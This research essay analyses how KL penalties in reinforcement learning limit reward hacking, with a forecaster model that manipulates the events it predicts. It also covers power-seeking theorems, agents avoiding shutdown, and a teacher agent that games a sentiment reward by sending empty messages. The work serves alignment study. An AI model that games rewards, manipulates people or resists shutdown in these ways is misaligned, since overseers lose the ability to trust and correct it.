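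Parameter sharing complicates this because an update that makes one answer more likely in a language model also changes the probability of related answers. Reinforcing a confident forecast on one question may make the model more confident on others, including questions where confidence would change the event. Chen and colleagues note that, for log-linear policies, natural policy gradient still multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its value if the features can express those values exactly. Training can therefore still follow the central path with some parameter sharing. If the features cannot distinguish two outputs with different rewards, no setting of the weights reproduces the exponential formula.

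With clipping, a higher reward doesn't necessarily raise an output's probability faster, because clipping removes the incentive to raise that probability further once it has risen by a set fraction since sampling. If clipping held every increase to 20%, a report's probability would need at least 22 updates to rise from 1% to 50%, however high its reward, and at least 72 to rise to 50% from one in a million.

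GRPO's division by the standard deviation has nearly the opposite effect, because rewards vary little while manipulation is rare. With exact averages and a natural gradient, the manipulation rate would reach one half at t = 1.37 from a base rate of 1% and at t = 1.57 from a base rate of one in a million, whatever the size of the gain. Finding an equivalent β therefore requires knowing how the recipe normalizes rewards, as well as the number of updates and the step size.

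### Evidence from language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide early evidence that a penalty and early stopping can have similar effects. They trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions, using a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, smaller "proxy" reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers then trained the policies against the proxies. Training long enough against a proxy lowered the gold score.

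In one experiment, researchers varied the KL penalty for a 1.2-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Whatever the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so the researchers likened its effect to early stopping.

The proxy score did not follow this pattern. At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one. Two runs at the same point on the central path would have had equal proxy scores, so at least one kind of run was off the path. Predicting manipulation requires the proxy score, because Δ is a gain in the reward used in training. The experiment therefore supports the equivalence for answer quality but not for the reward gain in the share formula.

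A comparison with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, suggests that the runs without a penalty were off the central path. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. Policies on the central path are regularized optima, which have the highest expected reward possible at their divergence, so a policy on the path would have done at least as well as best-of-n at the same divergence. Much of the movement under PPO must therefore have done little to increase reward.

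Other observations fit the theory but support it only weakly. Early on the central path, the expected reward rises by about tV and the KL divergence by about t²V/2, where V is the variance of the reward under π0. The gain in reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian view did not explain. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in their proxy scores, and they found that without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. However, almost any smooth path away from π0 starts this way.

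Gao and colleagues caution that the early-stopping result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained. The models date from 2022, and they considered them too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning without a penalty finds the policy closest to the original model among those that solve a new task. The paper proves this for pass/fail rewards, a finite set of outputs and a convex family of policies, under some regularity conditions. The derived policy minimizes KL(π, π0) among those that always pass, which agrees with Müller and Cayci's limit in the one-step case.

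In the proof, training alternates between conditioning the policy on passing and fitting the closest policy in the family to the result. Plain gradient steps on separate logits instead widen the lead of the more common passing output, as the exploit example shows. GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with equal rewards for 1 and 2 is also evidence against applying the theorem directly to language models. The closest optimal policy would have kept both numbers, but nearly all their runs lost one.

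The main experiments in *RL's Razor* test the weaker claim that reinforcement learning moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. They used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, and compared dozens of runs with fine-tuning on supplied answers. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their ability on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned models often lost a lot of it.

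Divergence from the original model on the new task predicted how much the models forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-classification problem and 71% in the language-model experiments. On the science task, a method that learned only from its own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while one that learned from both good and bad answers written by other models behaved like fine-tuning. This suggests that sampling from the model itself, rather than punishing wrong answers, causes the smaller shift.

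One result suggests that reinforcement learning approached the closest solution without reaching it. In the image problem, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy with the least divergence from the original model. A network fine-tuned on those labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison is not exact, because the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π0, π), while the theorem is about KL(π, π0). The researchers also say they do not know whether their findings hold for frontier models.

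*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding with other tasks and with Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). The trade-offs between learning and forgetting were similar, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. They conclude that sampling from the current model matters more for limiting forgetting than the penalty does.

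With pass/fail rewards, the exponential formula would predict little difference between those settings anyway. At β = 0.05, it multiplies the odds of passing by e²⁰, or about 500 million, so the target is almost the same as the limit without a penalty. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about forecasting, where a manipulative report may gain only 0.15 in reward. With that gain, a β of 0.05 would keep a behavior that starts at 1% of forecasts below 20%.

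*Retaining by Doing* also reports a case in which reinforcement learning forgets more than fine-tuning. In a simulation, the policy was a single bell curve that initially covered old knowledge and had to move to a new task. To reach the same level on the new task, the policy lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge under the objective representing reinforcement learning, compared with 0.64 under the one representing fine-tuning. When the policy had two bell curves, one could move while the other stayed in place, and reinforcement learning forgot less than fine-tuning. Sampling from the current policy therefore does not guarantee a small shift if the policy is not flexible enough to make one.

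These studies measure scores, forgetting or total divergence, none of which shows whether a policy has the form π0 exp(r/β). A more direct check plots log(π(y)/π0(y)) against average reward for many outputs to the same prompt. On the central path, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β, where β is the effective penalty at that stage of training. Scatter around the line shows how far the policy is from any optimum of this form. For example, if manipulation with a reward gain of 0.15 has risen from 1% to 3% of outputs, the change in its odds implies an effective β of 0.13. If other outputs imply very different values, no single β describes the policy.

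### Behaviors that training never samples

The theoretical times above all assume exact averages, in which even a one-in-a-million report contributes its small share to every update. Actual training reinforces only sampled outputs, which is how Shenfeld and colleagues explain the small shifts they observed.

Suppose a forecaster's training run samples about 51,000 answers, or roughly seven for each of the 7,076 questions that Turtel and colleagues used. If the policy manipulates one time in a million, such a run would contain 0.05 manipulative answers on average. About 95% of such runs would contain none, so training could not directly reinforce the behavior in them. At β = 0.01 the regularized optimum would manipulate 77% of the time, but the trained policy would probably still manipulate about one time in a million.

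A single appearance might not change much either. If clipping held the increase to 20%, the behavior would go from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million, and the next example would appear after another 830,000 answers on average. A behavior with a base rate of 1% would appear about 510 times in the same run, which gives training many examples to reinforce. For a 95% chance of at least one appearance, the base rate has to be at least about 1 in 17,000.

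The relevant rate is how often the whole behavior occurs, not how often one exact text does. A model may have thousands of ways to justify an alarming forecast, each extremely unlikely. If reinforcing one also strengthens the others, their probabilities should be added together. Because parameters are shared, training can even make a behavior that has never appeared more common by reinforcing a similar one.

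The rate can also change during training. In the earlier example, reports form a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Reports at or beyond 0% and 100% are five standard deviations away, so 51,000 samples from the starting model would contain about 0.03 of them on average. But reports of 60% or 70% are common and already gain a little from steering. Reinforcing them widens the curve, to a standard deviation of 16 points at an effective β of 0.02. Another 51,000 samples would then contain about 80 extreme reports. The sampling limit protects against a manipulative behavior that is both rare and isolated, but gives much less protection if smaller, rewarded steps lead to it.

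## Extending the calculation to behavior over many steps

So far, the forecaster has made one choice and received one reward. An agent that browses the web, trades or publishes every day makes many choices, and early ones can change the rewards for later ones. A regularized optimum still exists in this setting, but the agent may incur the penalty for departing from π0 only once and benefit from the departure for the rest of the episode.

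### The regularized Bellman equations

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterward, and let V(s) be the value of being in situation s before choosing. Both count future penalties as well as future rewards. For a KL penalty they satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(next situation)]

V(s) = β log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

In the first equation, r is the immediate reward and E averages over the situations that might follow, using their real probabilities. After the last step there is no next situation, so Q is just the reward, and one can solve the equations backward from there. The second equation is β log Z from the one-step derivation, with Q in place of the reward. It gives the highest average Q that any policy can achieve after subtracting its penalty, so V lies between the average Q under π0 and the largest Q. The optimal policy is

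π\*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives these equations for β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, and notes that any other reference policy can be incorporated into the reward. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) gives a similar recursion for language models that call tools and read the results.

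For example, suppose a forecaster first chooses whether to publish its forecast or seal it until the event is over. The reference policy does each half the time. A sealed forecast is always 50% and earns −0.25. A published one follows the worked example, where the honest report also earns −0.25 and the manipulative one, with a base rate of 1%, earns −0.10. Publishing has no reward of its own, but it makes manipulation possible:

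| β | Extra value of publishing | Probability of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 51% |
| 0.02 | 0.059 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.104 | 99.997% |

Without a penalty, the extra value would be 0.15 and the forecaster would always publish. At β = 0.1, the opportunity to manipulate adds almost no value because the policy would rarely use it. At β = 0.02, the forecaster seeks an audience so that it can manipulate.

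These values assume that training counts the later penalties that follow from the first choice against that choice. Training with the token-by-token penalties that Tang and Munos criticize does not do this.

### Deterministic and random surroundings

If every action has one definite result, then Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus the V of that result. The policy formula then multiplies each action's reference probability by exp((r + V(next) − V(s))/β). Along a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of situations and actions, every V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

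π\*(trajectory) = π0(trajectory) exp(total reward/β) / Z.

This is the one-step formula with the trajectory as the output. Text generation meets the condition. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) treats each token as an action, and the next situation is the text so far plus that token. A tool call also meets it if the tool adds no randomness. The earlier calculations for complete forecasts therefore still hold when a model writes the forecast one token at a time.

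Agents that act on the outside world usually don't meet it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the effects of their actions are typically unknown and may be random, that rewards may come late, and that some actions may be irreversible. Q then contains the average of V over everything that might have happened, while the trajectory contains only what did happen. The cancellation is incomplete, and each random event leaves a factor of

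exp(−(V(next) − E[V(next)])/β).

A policy controls its actions but not its luck, so lucky trajectories are less common than you would predict from their total reward, and unlucky ones are more common. This is the multi-step version of the earlier result about gambles.

Levine shows that conditioning a model of the world on success favors risk here too, because it replaces E[V] with β log E[exp(V/β)], which a single very good but unlikely outcome can dominate. Levine corrects this by fitting the policy while holding the world's probabilities fixed, which restores the ordinary average. Under that average, a false alarm that almost never moves the market has little value.

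### One-time costs and lasting gains

Suppose beginning to manipulate adds 10 nats of KL divergence, which means that π0 does it about once in 22,000 episodes. Afterward the agent receives 0.01 more reward per step than an honest agent, with no further increase in KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the initial penalty is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the extra reward equals it after 100 steps.

The trajectory formula shows how sharply manipulation increases with episode length. In a deterministic environment, the odds of manipulation are about e⁻¹⁰ × exp(0.01T/0.1) for an episode of T steps. The regularized optimum therefore manipulates in 0.7% of 50-step episodes, 50% of 100-step episodes and 99.3% of 150-step episodes. In general, the break-even length is β times the one-time divergence, divided by the gain per step. Making the first move even rarer under π0 increases this length only logarithmically. If π0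 makes that move once in a million episodes, the break-even length is 138 steps.

A forecaster can easily gain 0.01 per step. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening each day, and one alarming report permanently raises that chance to 60%. Honest forecasts scored −0.25 on average before the report and score −0.24 after it, because the event is slightly more predictable. The forecaster manipulated once and can be honest from then on. If π0 reports the new probability as readily as the old one, there is no further penalty.

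The calculation depends heavily on that assumption. The gain might instead last only while the agent keeps manipulating, and π0 might have some probability of stopping for good after each step. If π0 continues 99% of the time, always continuing adds 0.01 nats per step, a penalty of 0.001 in reward, and break-even moves from 100 steps to about 111. If π0 continues only 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.0105 per step, which is more than the gain, so manipulation never becomes the majority behavior, however long the episode lasts. The optimal policy then begins manipulating at most about 19 times as often as π0 does.

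The KL penalty for continuing to manipulate depends on how the reference model π0 behaves after the first manipulative step. A language model continues the text it is given, so manipulation earlier in a conversation may make further manipulation more likely under π0, which would lower the penalty for continuing. If π0 instead tends to correct itself, each further manipulative step adds to the penalty.

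Discounting also limits the gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of 0.01 per step has a present value of 1, which just offsets the initial penalty. With a factor of 0.9, the present value is 0.1, and manipulation becomes only 2.7 times as common as under π0.

Because early changes have the most time to increase reward, the optimal policy tends to depart from π0 mostly near the start, as an agent did in at least one experiment. The per-step average over an episode doesn't show this concentration. In the 100-step example, that average is only 0.1 nats for a manipulative episode.

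### Entropy bonuses and the number of options

For a single choice, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, apart from a constant β log k, where k is the number of available actions. Over many steps, if k differs between situations and the agent can influence which situations it reaches, the β log k term gives it an incentive to reach those with more available actions.

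With an entropy bonus, the value of a situation is V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β), a sum instead of a weighted average. At β = 0.1, a situation with ten actions worth 0.9 each has a value of

0.9 + 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 1.13.

A situation with one action worth 1 has a value of 1. A policy that can choose between this situation and one with ten actions, each worth less than 1, chooses the one with ten actions 79% of the time.

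*Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) analyzes this effect. In one example, an agent can either leave by a single route or enter a state that offers n further routes. All the routes earn the same total reward, and the agent takes the single route with probability 1/(n + 1), or about 9% of the time when n is ten.

Loops can make the effect worse. Suppose ten actions all lead back to the same situation, each with a reward of −0.2. At β = 0.1, choosing uniformly at random among them earns an entropy bonus of 0.23 per step, for a net gain of 0.03. The agent therefore benefits from looping forever, and without discounting the value of the loop is infinite. Mohammadpour and colleagues note that discounting reduces the risk of infinite values but does not fully remove the bias.

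They also tested a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the far corner. It can move up or down along each dimension, so a grid with n dimensions offers 2n actions. At β = 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent took a very long time to reach the corner when the grid had more than six dimensions. This is because the entropy bonus is at most 0.4 × ln 12 = 0.99 per step in six dimensions, but up to 0.4 × ln 14 = 1.06 in seven, which is more than the 1 point the agent loses per step.

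They solve this by dividing β by the log of the number of available actions, which makes the largest possible bonus the same everywhere. In the example with n routes, the agent then takes the single route one third of the time for any n. They also tested the correction on a drug-design problem, where an agent builds molecules from fragments. The uncorrected agent preferred to pass through situations with many possible additions, and the corrected agent achieved a higher median reward. They were concerned with performance, but an agent that gives up reward to keep more actions available is also a simple case of the option-seeking that worries safety researchers.

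A KL penalty removes this bonus because the reference probabilities in each situation add up to one. The penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a reward of β log π0(a|s) for each action, so each of ten actions that are equally likely under π0 gets an extra −0.23, which exactly cancels the bonus. The ten actions are then worth 0.9 together. If π0 is evenly split between the two situations, the trained policy picks the single better action 73% of the time. With the n routes, the trained policy takes the single route half the time if π0 is uniform in each situation.

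The agent still has a reason to preserve options it would use, as the example of the forecaster that chooses to publish shows, but having more options does not by itself benefit it.

A language model has the same number of possible tokens at every step, but a longer answer contains more steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an entropy bonus of strength 0.001, each extra token can add at most about 0.011. If training credits earlier choices with later entropy, 14 extra tokens could add as much as the manipulation gain of 0.15. An entropy term that affects only the current token's probabilities does not create this incentive to write longer answers.

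### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known formal arguments about option-seeking concern policies with no penalty. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define the power of a state as roughly the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in permanently has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

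The main argument relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the possible futures on the right include a copy of those on the left, in the sense that relabeling some states turns the left-hand futures into some of the right-hand ones. For every reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the relabeled states produces one that makes right better. So among all the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards across the states, at least as many favor right as favor left. In the theorems, "most" reward functions has this meaning.

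Shutdown is a state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent could instead end up in any of several other permanent states, policies that maximize average reward over unlimited time avoid shutdown for most reward functions in this sense. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen and surviving leads to thousands of possible futures.

The theorems apply to finite, fully observed environments, and irregular randomness can break the symmetries they require. They also count every shuffled reward function equally, although designers do not choose rewards at random. Tarsney (2025) raises related objections in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He also reports that the philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, finds little in the theorems to support strong worries about catastrophe. Using a framework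 that drops several assumptions about rewards and environments, Tarsney still finds that power is useful for most goals. However, he proves that no such notion of power ranks every pair of options, so it often gives no prediction. He expects it to be more predictive for agents that could gain near-absolute power.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument applies to any decision rule that can be redirected by changing its rewards, even if the rule is not optimal. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many shuffled reward functions favor the larger set as favor the smaller. This holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, including rules that minimize utility or choose at random among good enough options.

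It also holds for agents that choose by softmax, picking each outcome with probability proportional to exp(utility/β). In a deterministic environment, a policy trained with an entropy bonus chooses among whole trajectories this way. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. With β = 1, Pac-Man survives at least 99.3% of the time under four of the six possible orders and dies 99.3% of the time under the other two. An optimal agent would always survive under the same four orders and always die under the other two.

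A stronger entropy bonus makes survival more common across the orders. Once β exceeds about 10.4, Pac-Man is more likely to survive than die even when death has the highest utility, because there are two ways to survive and only one to die.

The theorem does not apply to a rule that cannot be redirected. One example Turner and Tadepalli mention is a policy that always takes the same action. Another is DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm that never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards outside that room could not influence DQN because it never reached them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect because they explore more.

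### Reference policies that favor shutdown

The KL-regularized optimum depends on π0 as well as on expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli cover one related rule, quantilization, which samples from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution, but they cover it only when the base distribution is uniform.

Their swapping argument requires an outcome's probability to follow its reward. If Pac-Man dies with probability 60% under one reward function, then swapping the rewards of death and the cherry must make him eat the cherry with probability at least 60%. Under a KL penalty, this holds whenever π0 makes the cherry at least as likely as death. If π0 makes each survival outcome at least as likely as death, the original two-to-one majority still follows. If π0 favors death, the result is no longer guaranteed and depends on β.

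To see when the conclusion itself fails, put the rewards on a smaller scale of 1, 0.5 and 0, so that β = 0.1 corresponds to the original example. Let π0 divide its remaining probability equally between the cherry and the apple. The table counts the orders, out of six, under which the regularized optimum is more likely to survive than die:

| Probability of death under π0 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
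|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 99% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 99.999% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

So a reference policy that strongly favors one outcome can remove or reverse the tendency, but only if the penalty is strong enough. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and R, and the reference policy π0 avoids shutdown with probability b. If β ln((1 − b)/b) exceeds R, then no reward function in that range makes the trained policy avoid shutdown more than half the time. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this requires b to be below about 1 in 22,000. With β = 0.01, b must be below about 10⁻⁴³, which is hard to establish for any real model.

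The number of outcomes matters much less with a KL penalty than with an entropy bonus. Suppose shutdown earns 1 and an agent that stays active can reach any of 1,000 outcomes worth 0.9 each. At β = 0.1 with an entropy bonus, the softmax policy stays active with odds of 368 to 1. If π0 gives shutdown and staying active equal probability, the KL-regularized optimum accepts shutdown with odds of 2.7 to 1, regardless of how many outcomes the agent could reach by staying active.

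This also limits how far one can argue from ignorance. Tarsney justifies treating all outcomes symmetrically by arguing that we know nothing about the agent's final goals. Developers may be uncertain what a reward will favor, but they can sample the reference policy and check how often it resists shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) identify a different uncertainty in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They show that, under certain assumptions, one can change the goal an agent learns so that the agent avoids shutdown, without changing its rewards on the training data. Good behavior in training would then not reveal which goal the agent had learned.

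Long episodes again weaken the protection from π0. If π0 accepts shutdown 99.999% of the time, one refusal incurs a KL penalty of 11.5 nats, or 1.15 in reward at β = 0.1. An agent that gets 0.01 more reward per step by staying active offsets this penalty after 115 steps. The shutdown theorem concerns average reward over unlimited time, where any one-time penalty averages out to zero.

Whether the agent gains by resisting shutdown therefore depends on how often the developers request it. If they repeat the request every 50 steps, and π0 still accepts 99.999% of the time after earlier refusals, each refusal incurs a penalty of 1.15 and gains only 0.5 before the next request. The penalty then outweighs the gain however long the episode lasts. If the earlier refusals in the agent's context make π0 more likely to refuse again, later refusals incur smaller penalties and repeated requests offer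 less protection.

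## Finding where the penalty fails to restrain manipulation

A KL penalty restrains manipulation only if the reference policy makes manipulation unlikely and the reward for it is not too large. Developers can be wrong about both. The reference policy may manipulate more often than the people it learned from, and the reward may contain errors large enough to outweigh the penalty. Some other penalties restrain rare manipulation much more strongly, but they also restrain rare good behavior.

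### Imitators and the people they imitate

A language model's reference policy largely imitates human writing. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a penalty for departing from this imitation reflects a policy's distance from the people being imitated.

Suppose trusted forecasters never publish an alarm for its effect on the market, but a model trained on their forecasts does so 1% of the time. KL(trusted, model) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is nearly perfect by the usual measure. Reward training at β = 0.1 then raises the rate to 4.3%, as in the worked example, and KL(trained, model) is only 0.03 nats. But KL(trained, trusted) is infinite, because the trained policy sometimes publishes alarms for their effect on the market, which the trusted forecasters never do.

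Imitation training makes KL(trusted, model) small and the penalty keeps KL(policy, model) small, but together they put no limit on KL(policy, trusted). This is because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two points close to a third are fairly close to each other.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that improving the imitation with more data may not solve this, even for an ideal learner. Their imitator considers every computable model of how the trusted people choose actions. It gives each model a starting weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length in bits of the program that computes it, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the people. This idealized method is called Solomonoff induction.

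Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Take any reward function U and any event E that has never happened before. Theorem 1 states that once E happens, some policy earns more than v, for any target v below the highest achievable value, while staying close to the imitator for the rest of the agent's life. Its total KL divergence depends on

L = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d,

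where ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The proof gives a limit of L × ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.)

The proof has four steps:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it.
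2. For every model the imitator considers, construct a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then runs this program. The twin is at most L bits longer.
3. The twin's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−L) times the original's. The two have made identical predictions so far, so no observation has changed this ratio.
4. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−L) of the imitator's total weight is on twins that now maximize reward. A policy that does the same thing has a divergence of at most −ln 2^(−L), which is L × ln 2.

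The limit doesn't depend on what the trusted people would do after E, or on how long the agent lives. More training data helps only by using up the simple events, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. The agent can also imitate people faithfully while it waits, which uses none of the divergence it is allowed. For example, a bank forecaster could publish honest numbers until interest rates first pass some round figure, then publish whatever scores best.

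How worrying this is depends on L, which nobody has measured for a real model. If L were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats. At β = 0.1, that would be a one-time penalty of 69, and an agent that gained 0.01 per step from manipulating would need about 6,900 steps to make up for it. A forecaster that makes one forecast and gains 0.15 from manipulating would do so most of the time only if β were below about 0.0002. The theorem is therefore mainly a concern for agents that run for many steps and accumulate large rewards.

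### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the score was the agent's reward. The agent chose its words for their effect on the student's replies, so any success would count as manipulation in the behavioral sense.

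The researchers first tried an ordinary per-token penalty but could not find a workable strength. Either the agent found a strategy whose high reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. A budget gives the same kind of optimum as a penalty, with β set so that the divergence uses up the budget.

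With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, because after several empty exchanges the original model also assigned a higher probability to further silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not keep the whole conversation silent, but it still used almost its entire budget trying to.

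GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first teacher named:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. This matches the earlier calculations, in which a one-time penalty brings a lasting gain, and shows the same pattern in a language model. It supports the researchers' advice to track total divergence instead of the average per token.

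Cohen and colleagues' evidence about imitation is less direct. A policy that always did something the original model does in one conversation out of 22,000 would use 10 nats of KL divergence. They think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the training conversations had a teacher who kept answering with silence. They conclude that the model overestimates how often people behave this way, but nobody counted those conversations. Language models also tend to continue any pattern in their context, which could explain, without any Bayesian uncertainty about people, why further silence came to add so little to the KL divergence.

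The researchers acknowledge other limitations. They did not confirm that near-optimal behavior is simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Solomonoff induction is not a realistic learning algorithm, and their model and training were too weak to show the full failure. They also did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

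### A reference policy that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference policy to a pessimistic imitator. This imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, instead of averaging over models. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

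For example, suppose three plausible models assign probabilities of 90%, 80% and 100% to an honest forecast, and 10%, 20% and 0% to an alarming one. The pessimistic imitator gives the honest forecast 80% of the time, never gives the alarming one, and asks for help the other 20% of the time. An average of the three models would give the alarming forecast 10% of the time, and reward training could then increase that probability.

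If the set contains the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Every policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so an upper limit on the first also limits the second. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for dropping models is below δ times the true model's starting weight.

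The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops and waits for a person, although requests become rarer because the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. A larger problem is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic class of models. A group of separately trained networks could approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. The remedy also assumes that the people being imitated do not manipulate.

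### Light and heavy tails in the reward

Even if the reference policy were perfect, the reward would still contain errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. They show that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how often very large errors occur under the reference policy.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. City sizes and financial returns are often roughly heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

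Suppose a policy wants to raise its average reward by 10 by exploiting outputs whose reward is too high by t. It needs to produce them with probability 10/t. The required divergence depends on how common they are under π0:

| Error t | Share of outputs needed | KL if π0 gives them 1/t³ | KL if π0 gives them e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
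| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain for almost no divergence by exploiting rarer and larger errors. It could gain 10,000 the same way, so no value of β limits the reward. The derivation of the regularized optimum assumed that the normalizing sum Z was finite. Here Z is infinite at every β, so there is no optimum to converge to. In the last row, 99.999% of the outputs are ordinary, and their true value is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

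With a light tail, a limit on the divergence also limits the gain in average reward. If the error X is also independent of the true value V, weakening the penalty helps. The exponential factor exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so training favors large errors without favoring high true value any less. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of V then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that V has no upper limit.

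This result depends heavily on the errors being independent of the true value V. In one of the paper's counterexamples, V follows a bell curve, and the reward contains errors only when V is between −1 and 1. Those errors also follow a bell curve, with twice the spread of V. Nearly all outputs with very high rewards are then mediocre ones with large errors, and their average true value returns to zero. This resembles manipulation, where the unwanted extra reward comes only from particular outputs.

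Even a reward of 0 or 1 can produce such errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that under the KL-regularized optimum, the share of hacks among passing answers does not change on any given prompt, as in the flawed-grader example, but the share across all prompts can still rise. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 50%, and 2% of their passing answers are hacks. The other half are hard, with a pass rate of 1%, and half of their passing answers are hacks. Hacks make up 2.9% of all passing answers at first and 26% once nearly every answer passes, because hard prompts then contribute about as many passes as easy ones.

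To see which kind of tail real rewards have, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

Sampling reveals little about extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. The best one scored about 2.57 above the Llama model's average, but its log-probability under that model was −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 0.026 to the average reward and 13.35 nats to the KL divergence. This is very little reward for the added divergence, unlike in the heavy-tailed example.

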